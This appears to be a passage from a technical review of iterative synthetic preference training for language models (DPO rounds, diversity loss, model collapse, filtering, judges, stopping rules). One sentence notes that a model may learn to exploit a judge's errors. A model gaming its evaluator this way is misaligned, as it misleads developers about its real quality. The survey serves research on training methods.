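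They argue that this eventually stops DPO from working. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers, they prove under certain smoothness assumptions that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The left-hand side is the length of the difference that sets the direction of a DPO step. It must approach zero as the representations converge, if $C$ doesn't grow. But $C$ depends on the pair, so the bound doesn't determine how soon the signal becomes too weak. In the experiment, the model was still improving in the fourth round, even though the gap was much smaller.

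The remedy was to take the lowest-scoring answer from the current model and the lowest-scoring one from the initial model, and use whichever scored lower as the rejected answer. This raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. The win-rate comparison slightly favours the remedy, which picks the worst of 14 answers instead of seven and so requires more generation. Still, the result suggests that the shrinking gap had been limiting the model's improvement.

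The judge can also limit progress. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a judge that does not improve along with the model stops giving informative feedback, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's errors. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both versions of self-rewarding improved considerably.

### Is diversity falling too?

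Jiang and colleagues directly measured average pairwise distance across rounds of SPARTA, their method in which ten models compete. The ten models started as versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on different data. In each of eight rounds, pairs of models answered 1,000 prompts, the other eight judged the answers, and all ten trained on the results. For comparison, one model trained by self-rewarding wrote ten answers to each test prompt.

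| Method | Distance after round 1 | Distance after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, one answer from each of ten models | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Self-rewarding, ten answers from one model | 0.129 | 0.134 |

Self-rewarding slightly increased diversity by this measure. SPARTA reduced it, and by the end its ten models were barely more diverse than the single model, probably because training all ten on the same preference pairs made them more alike.

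The self-rewarding result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model had hardly changed and so had little opportunity to lose diversity. Its score for following instructions was 5.56 out of 10, against 5.36 for the best initial model, while SPARTA reached 7.12. SPARTA's score kept rising over eight rounds as its diversity fell, so falling diversity didn't prevent improvement.

In SPARTA, starting with ten different models gave results 18.5% better than starting with ten copies of one model, averaged over three tasks. The chosen and rejected answers in SPARTA's pairs also differed more than those in self-rewarding, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.93.

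How much diversity DPO removes may depend on how much is left. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured models after each stage of training. A reasoning model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then removed little more. A chat model lost more diversity in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO increased diversity slightly. The paper compared successive training stages rather than repeated rounds of DPO, but its results suggest that the first round could cause most of the loss of diversity.

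### When rounds stop helping

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of stagnation with SPIN, a method that always takes the chosen answer from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the current model. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.587 on six benchmarks before training, then 0.596, 0.590 and 0.586 after the first, second and third rounds. After the first round, the probabilities of the model's new answers hardly changed from one round to the next.

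Part of the problem was that SPIN labeled all of the model's answers as rejected, even though GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of them as at least as good as the dataset's answers. Yang and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but its answer to a request for a clothing review begins "I am incapable of purchasing clothes", which sounds more like a chatbot than a person.

They also argue that the chosen and rejected answers already differ so much in probability that the loss is small and provides little learning signal. This doesn't follow from the formula they give. Each round uses the current model as its reference, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, whatever the probabilities of its answers. A simpler explanation is that only the rejected answers were new in each round. The prompts and chosen answers were reused, and the model had already been fine-tuned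 on them.

The paper's own method uses GPT-4o-mini to decide which answer is better and adds trainable noise to the reference model's predictions. With these changes, the average reached 0.612. Performance therefore did not have to stagnate over repeated rounds, although the improvement relied partly on GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge.

### Model collapse

In related work, researchers have studied models that learn repeatedly from text or images generated by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare kinds of content gradually disappear. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this effect, known as model collapse, mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

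Chance alone can cause this loss of diversity. Suppose each model learns the exact frequencies of different kinds of answer in a sample of $n$ answers and writes the next sample. A kind of answer missing from one sample never returns, because the next model learns a frequency of zero for it. Let $H$ be the probability that two random answers are of different kinds. Each round multiplies the expected value of $H$ by $1 - 1/n$. With ten answers per sample, it falls to 35% of its original value after ten rounds and to 0.5% after fifty.

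Keeping the old data limits the loss in $H$. If each new sample joins all the earlier ones, starting with a sample of real data, the factor for round $t$ is $1 - 1/(nt^2)$. The losses shrink so quickly that, even with ten answers per round, $H$ never falls below 84% of its original value on average. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) similarly found, in both experiments and theory, that error grew without limit when synthetic data replaced real data, but not when the two accumulated together.

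*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when collapse is avoided, a model trained on an accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data can be worse than one trained only on the real part. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists despite mixing. Using several models may slow the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of models. Using four models gave the best text prediction over ten rounds, and the best number of models grew with the number of rounds.

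These studies mostly concern unfiltered samples, whereas preference training uses selected ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on selected outputs optimises the preferences behind the selection, much as in the three-answer example. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the side effect in an image generator, which produced more and more aeroplanes when selection favoured them over nine other kinds of object. Mixing in real images brought its output closer to the original proportions.

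### Which assumptions fit preference pairs?

Part of the collapse theory applies to preference data. If the current model is the only source of the next round's pairs, a kind of answer it never writes can't appear in them. Yuan and colleagues also trained each round only on new pairs, which matches the theory's assumption that new data replaces old.

Collapse theory makes other assumptions that were meant for pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate its data from scratch. DPO starts from a trained model and limits how far training moves it, so the model doesn't automatically forget whatever is missing from the pairs. In DPO, the model also learns from rejected answers, which the theory leaves out. The theory treats any departure from the original distribution as an error, but alignment is meant to change that distribution. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves human filtering, as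 in RLHF, to future work.

Random sampling also removes little diversity at the scale of these experiments. In the simple model above, four rounds with 5,000 answers each reduce $H$ by less than 0.1%. Very rare kinds of answer can still vanish, but over a few rounds, selection by a flawed judge threatens diversity more than random sampling does.

### Fresh pairs against old ones

The main argument for training in rounds is that new pairs show the mistakes the model makes now. Older pairs may correct mistakes it no longer makes, and their chosen answers may be worse than what it currently writes. Generating pairs with the current model, known as on-policy generation, can therefore make each pair more useful even if the pairs are less diverse.

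The evidence supports this more clearly for chosen answers than for rejected ones. Wang and colleagues tested a method that kept the dataset's answers as the chosen ones and rejected the current model's lowest-scoring answer. It reached 9.8% after four rounds, compared with 19.9% when both answers came from the current model. Among methods with a single training run per round, the best four-round result was 25.7%, from one that combined fresh chosen answers with rejected ones that could be old.

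Repeated rounds have given mixed results compared with training on a fixed dataset. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a single training run on UltraFeedback gave Llama 3 8B a win rate of 22.0%. Four rounds of self-rewarding raised this slightly, to 24.8%, but four rounds of picking the best and worst of five fresh answers reached only 14.2%. UltraFeedback's answers come from a range of models, some of them much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so their quality may have mattered more than whether they were fresh.

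None of these experiments isolates the effect of freshness. A developer could do so by training two copies of the model from the end of the first round on the same new prompts, with the same judge and number of pairs. One copy would learn from pairs written by the initial model and the other from pairs written by the current model. Measuring the distance between answers within each dataset would also show how much less diverse the fresh pairs were, alongside any improvement.

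## What keeps additional synthetic pairs useful?

Additional pairs stay useful if the developer addresses whatever is limiting the dataset. New prompts help when the old ones yield few new answers, asking for several different answers at once helps when the model keeps repeating itself, and a better judge helps when labels are unreliable. Filtering improves a dataset's quality but doesn't add variety. Answers from other models add variety, but they can make the trained model less safe, especially if they are always the chosen answers.

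### New prompts

Dong and colleagues train a model to write prompts from keywords. They take two keywords from one prompt and a third from an unrelated prompt, then train the model to reproduce the first prompt from all three, so that it learns to ignore a word that doesn't fit. To generate a new prompt, they give the model three keywords from one paragraph of web text. These words usually belong together, and different paragraphs lead to different subjects, so much of the variety comes from the web text.

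To test the prompts, they drew 20,000 from each of several sources and trained Llama 3 8B for one round. One source was Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a model writes new prompts after seeing examples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two ways of making pairs.

| Source of prompts | SynPO pairs | Best and worst of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 23.8% | 7.8% |
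| Self-Instruct | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Keywords and UltraFeedback mixed | 23.4% | 14.2% |

The keyword prompts were the least similar to one another, but their advantage in training was small. Their half-point lead over UltraFeedback is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.5 points for a plain win rate near 24% on 805 questions. Mixing the two sources added five points with one kind of pair but none with the other.

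Personas made a larger difference for Yin and colleagues. They took short character descriptions from Persona Hub, a public collection, and had the model write only one prompt for each. Using 10,000 prompts raised Gemma 2 9B's plain win rate from 39.3% to 72.3% with personas and to 62.5% without them. Repeats made up 0.7% of the prompts with personas and 45.7% without them.

If that figure is the share of redundant prompts, the set without personas had about 5,400 distinct prompts and the set with personas about 9,900. The set without personas still produced 70% of the improvement, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But avoiding repetition is not enough, because 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts had no repeats but gave the lowest win rate, 55.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model handled UltraFeedback's mathematics and reasoning prompts badly.

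These results come from training with SimPO. When Yin and colleagues used DPO on the same generated data, the win rate reached only 49.8%, so the training method mattered more than the source of the prompts.

Training longer on old prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Dong and colleagues trained a model on pairs built from their 18,000 starting prompts, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%. More passes over the same pairs lowered the rate to 22.4%, while four rounds of SynPO, each with new prompts, reached 32.1%. The chosen answers in the pairs also improved over the four rounds, so new prompts don't account for the whole difference.

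### Several answers in one request

New prompts don't help if a model gives the same kind of answer to all of them. In experiments that preceded the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single output. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In the dataset itself, the first turn of each conversation has three answers written this way and one ordinary Llama answer.

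The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the request mentioned neither kind of value. If every separately sampled answer had the same chance of reflecting traditional values, reaching 60% with separate sampling would take about 23 answers per prompt instead of four.

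Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They built three datasets on the same prompts. In the first, one Llama model generated each answer separately. In the second, the separate answers came from 21 models. In the third, the one Llama model wrote its answers together and had to vary them. A judge based on GPT-4o marked whichever answer better expressed a target value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either set of separate answers beat their original versions on that value about half the time, which is chance. Models fine-tuned on answers written together won about 70–90% of comparisons, so the one model was a better source when it had to vary its answers than 21 models sampled separately. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the test shows that the models learned the target value, but not that their answers improved in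 general.

A developer can also favour variety when choosing pairs. Diverse Preference Optimization, a method from 2025, takes a rare answer from among the good ones as chosen and a common answer from among the poor ones as rejected. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time, and eight of them compare it to a river. The best river metaphor has a reward of 8.2, and the only glacier metaphor has a reward of 8.0. Ordinary selection chooses the river. Selection by rarity chooses the glacier, despite its slightly lower reward, and makes it more likely in the next round. However, a rare answer with a high score may be one that the reward model has misjudged, so a second scorer would be a sensible check.

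### Filtering

The simplest filter discards any new sample that is too similar to one already in the dataset. Self-Instruct filtered prompts this way. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely kinds of answer, 1,000 draws contain about 632 kinds. Removing the repeats leaves one answer of each kind, which makes the dataset more diverse, but it still covers only about 632 kinds.

Such a filter also rejects a growing share of what the model generates. The model has to write an average of 2.7 answers for each one the filter keeps after 1,000 draws, and about 150 after 5,000. A rising rejection rate is therefore a useful warning that a source is running out of new answers.

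Removing repeats reduces the influence of common answers, such as the river metaphors, on training. Clustering is a milder correction, in which a developer groups samples by their embeddings and keeps at most a fixed number from each group. This gives rare kinds of answers more weight, but it can't add kinds that the model never wrote.

A developer can combine the labels of repeated pairs before discarding the copies, which preserves the evidence the repeats provide about the correct label. If each label is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three labels and 68% with five.

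A similarity threshold can also remove the wrong samples. A threshold of 0.8 would mark many of the different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data as duplicates, so a developer should read some of the discarded samples before choosing a threshold.

Another filter selects pairs by reward margin, the gap between the two answers' scores. As SynPO's model improves, many of its answers no longer need rewriting, and the two answers in a pair can end up almost equally good. Dong and colleagues therefore keep only pairs with a large margin. An upper limit also seems wise, because very extreme rejected answers can harm training. A fixed range is safer than keeping, say, the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins, which become more extreme as the pool grows.

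The quality of the scorer may matter as well. Dong and colleagues filtered Mistral 7B's pairs with a 0.4-billion-parameter scorer, and the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 34.7% to 31.1% over four rounds. They filtered Llama 3 8B's pairs with an 8-billion-parameter scorer, and accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. They credit the better scorer, though they also trained a different model in each experiment.

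### More than one model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied self-rewarding, found in *More is Less* that adding other models to escape one model's habits can weaken safety. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only the source of the answers. Afterwards they gave each model 100 requests designed to elicit harmful answers.

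The table shows averages over the six models. The third column is the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness score. The last column counts every response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people in an existing dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 85.7% |
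| From a larger model | Model's own | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Preferred by people in an existing dataset | Rejected by people in that dataset | 25.7% | 73.7% |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3% | 54.2% |

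Self-generated pairs gave the safest result for all six models when GPT-4o rated the responses. But pairs from the pool of 11 models did at least as well every time when safety was measured by counting refusal phrases. GPT-4o's scores are probably more meaningful, because the phrase count treats a harmless answer as a failure if it doesn't contain a standard refusal. Still, the disagreement makes it less certain that self-generated pairs are better than pairs from the large pool.

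The difference is much larger between rows in which outside answers were always chosen and rows in which answers from every source could be chosen or rejected. When the chosen answer always comes from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model itself, DPO can fit the training data by learning to tell the two models' answers apart. Wang and colleagues found signs of this. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. They could not identify the feature responsible. In one test, 51% of responses were harmful. That figure was 49% after they matched answer lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

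Other models' answers didn't bring a clear benefit in exchange. Each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by no more than two percentage points, whichever data it trained on. Those benchmarks are a poor measure of the quality of longer answers, where variety might matter more.

Curci and colleagues analyze the problem of fixed roles mathematically. With several pairs of writers, how well a stylistic feature predicts the label depends on the average difference in how often chosen and rejected writers use it. If the writer who uses the feature more often is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, the differences cancel.

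Their own method without a judge cancels only part of the difference. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, picked two tiers for each prompt, and took the answer from the higher tier as chosen. Suppose that the top, middle and bottom tiers use bullet points in shares $h$, $m$ and $l$ of their answers. If each combination of tiers is equally common, the average difference is

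$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(h-m)+(h-l)+(m-l)\big] = \tfrac{2}{3}(h-l)$$

With $h$ at 80% and $l$ at 30%, guessing from bullet points alone picks the chosen answer 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a single pair of writers from the top and bottom tiers. The shortcut remains because top-tier answers are always chosen and bottom-tier answers always rejected. This may be one reason the method improved on single pairs but fell well short of judged data, where a judge compares the answers themselves and can choose or reject an answer from any model.

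Style differences between chosen and rejected answers can also cancel out across a dataset but persist within subjects. If the chosen answers have more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in coding, the overall difference may be zero, yet a model can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject. A developer should therefore check style differences subject by subject.

### Information from outside the model

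When a model judges its own answers badly, generating more pairs mostly adds more bad labels. Zhou and colleagues give the judge extra information. In their language experiments, Llama 2 7B writes five answers and GPT-4o ranks them using web searches and a reward model. If the pair scores below a quality threshold, the system revises the instructions to both models and tries again. With GPT-4o judging alone, the trained model averaged 56.9 on language benchmarks. Adding the searches and reward model raised the average to 59.9, and adding the retries raised it to 61.0.

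They also checked the judge on image questions. It was right 89.6% of the time with tools and retries and 67.2% without them. If the judge's labelling errors were random, one pair labelled with tools and retries would be as useful as about five labelled without them. The comparison used two different sets of 100 hand-picked examples, so it gives only a rough idea of the gain.

A model's own judgments can produce better training data than an outside judge's. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on the same kind of data, labeled by different judges. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 56.5% before training to 70.3% when it judged its own answers. It reached 71.5% with GPT-4o-mini's labels, 63.4% with GPT-4o's, and only 58.4% with Llama 3 8B's. When Llama wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, the result was 67.3%, so the judge mattered more than the writer. But self-judging failed for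 Llama 3.2 3B, whose win rate fell from 21.9% to 20.1%.

For tasks with checkable answers, the judge can be replaced by a verifier, a program that might run code against tests or compare a numerical answer with the correct one. Its labels don't depend on style, but it can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right result.

Human labels are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, and the most expensive. The Community Alignment annotators earned \$28 to \$90 an hour. If a comparison took two minutes, the pay alone would be \$0.93 to \$3.00. In Geng and colleagues' example, GPT-4o scored the answers for about four cents per prompt. A small budget for human labels is probably best spent on prompts where machine judges disagree and on checking the final model.

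Human-written answers are most useful where the model cannot write good ones. Zhou and colleagues found that medical image models could not write good enough chosen answers, so they used reference answers from existing datasets and took only the rejected answers from the model. Keeping some real data also limits the loss of variety over repeated rounds, but the best share of real data for preference pairs is unknown.

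### A stopping rule

A developer can decide when to stop by generating pairs in batches and measuring what each batch adds. In a hypothetical example, a batch of 10,000 pairs costs \$400, including labelling, training and evaluation, and the developer values each percentage point of win rate at \$250. A batch then pays for itself if it raises the win rate by at least 1.6 points.

After each batch, the developer records three numbers:

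- **New clusters.** If a new pair's embedding is not close to the centre of any existing cluster, it starts a new one.
- **Reward gap.** This is the average for the new batch alone.
- **Held-out win rate.** The developer retrains the starting model on all pairs so far and tests it on 5,000 prompts that never appear in training. The learning rate has to be tuned again for each size of dataset.

| Batch | New clusters | Reward gap | Win rate | Gain in points | Value of gain |
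|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 20.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 900 | 0.60 | 30.0% | 10.0 | \$2,500 |
| 2 | 310 | 0.59 | 34.0% | 4.0 | \$1,000 |
| 3 | 140 | 0.60 | 36.0% | 2.0 | \$500 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.58 | 36.8% | 0.8 | \$200 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.59 | 37.1% | 0.3 | \$75 |

The fourth batch is the first to cost more than it returns. One weak batch could be due to chance, because a win rate near 36% on 5,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The developer therefore stops only after two weak batches in a row, which in this case means after the fifth.

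Yin and colleagues' results show that gains can resume after a plateau. Their model's length-controlled win rate was 70.3% with 10,000 pairs and 70.1% with 20,000, then rose to 72.3% with 40,000 and 76.0% with 60,000. Stopping at 20,000 would have missed a further gain of nearly six points. However, the plain win rate peaked at 74.1% with 10,000 pairs and was 71.6% with 60,000, so a developer has to choose the measure before looking at the results.

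The other two columns help find the cause of a slowdown. In the example, the reward gap is steady while new clusters have almost disappeared, which suggests that the prompts have run out. A new source of prompts may restart the gains, so one batch from it is worth testing before stopping. If new clusters had kept appearing while the reward gap shrank, the developer would check the answers and the judge instead. If neither had changed, the model may already have learned most of what it can from this kind of pair.

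The clusters also allow a forecast of how many new clusters the next batch will add before it is generated. Dividing the number of single-member clusters by the total number of pairs estimates the chance that the next pair will start a new cluster. If 200 of the 50,000 pairs are alone in their clusters, that chance is about 0.4%, so another 10,000 pairs from the same source would add at most about 40 clusters.
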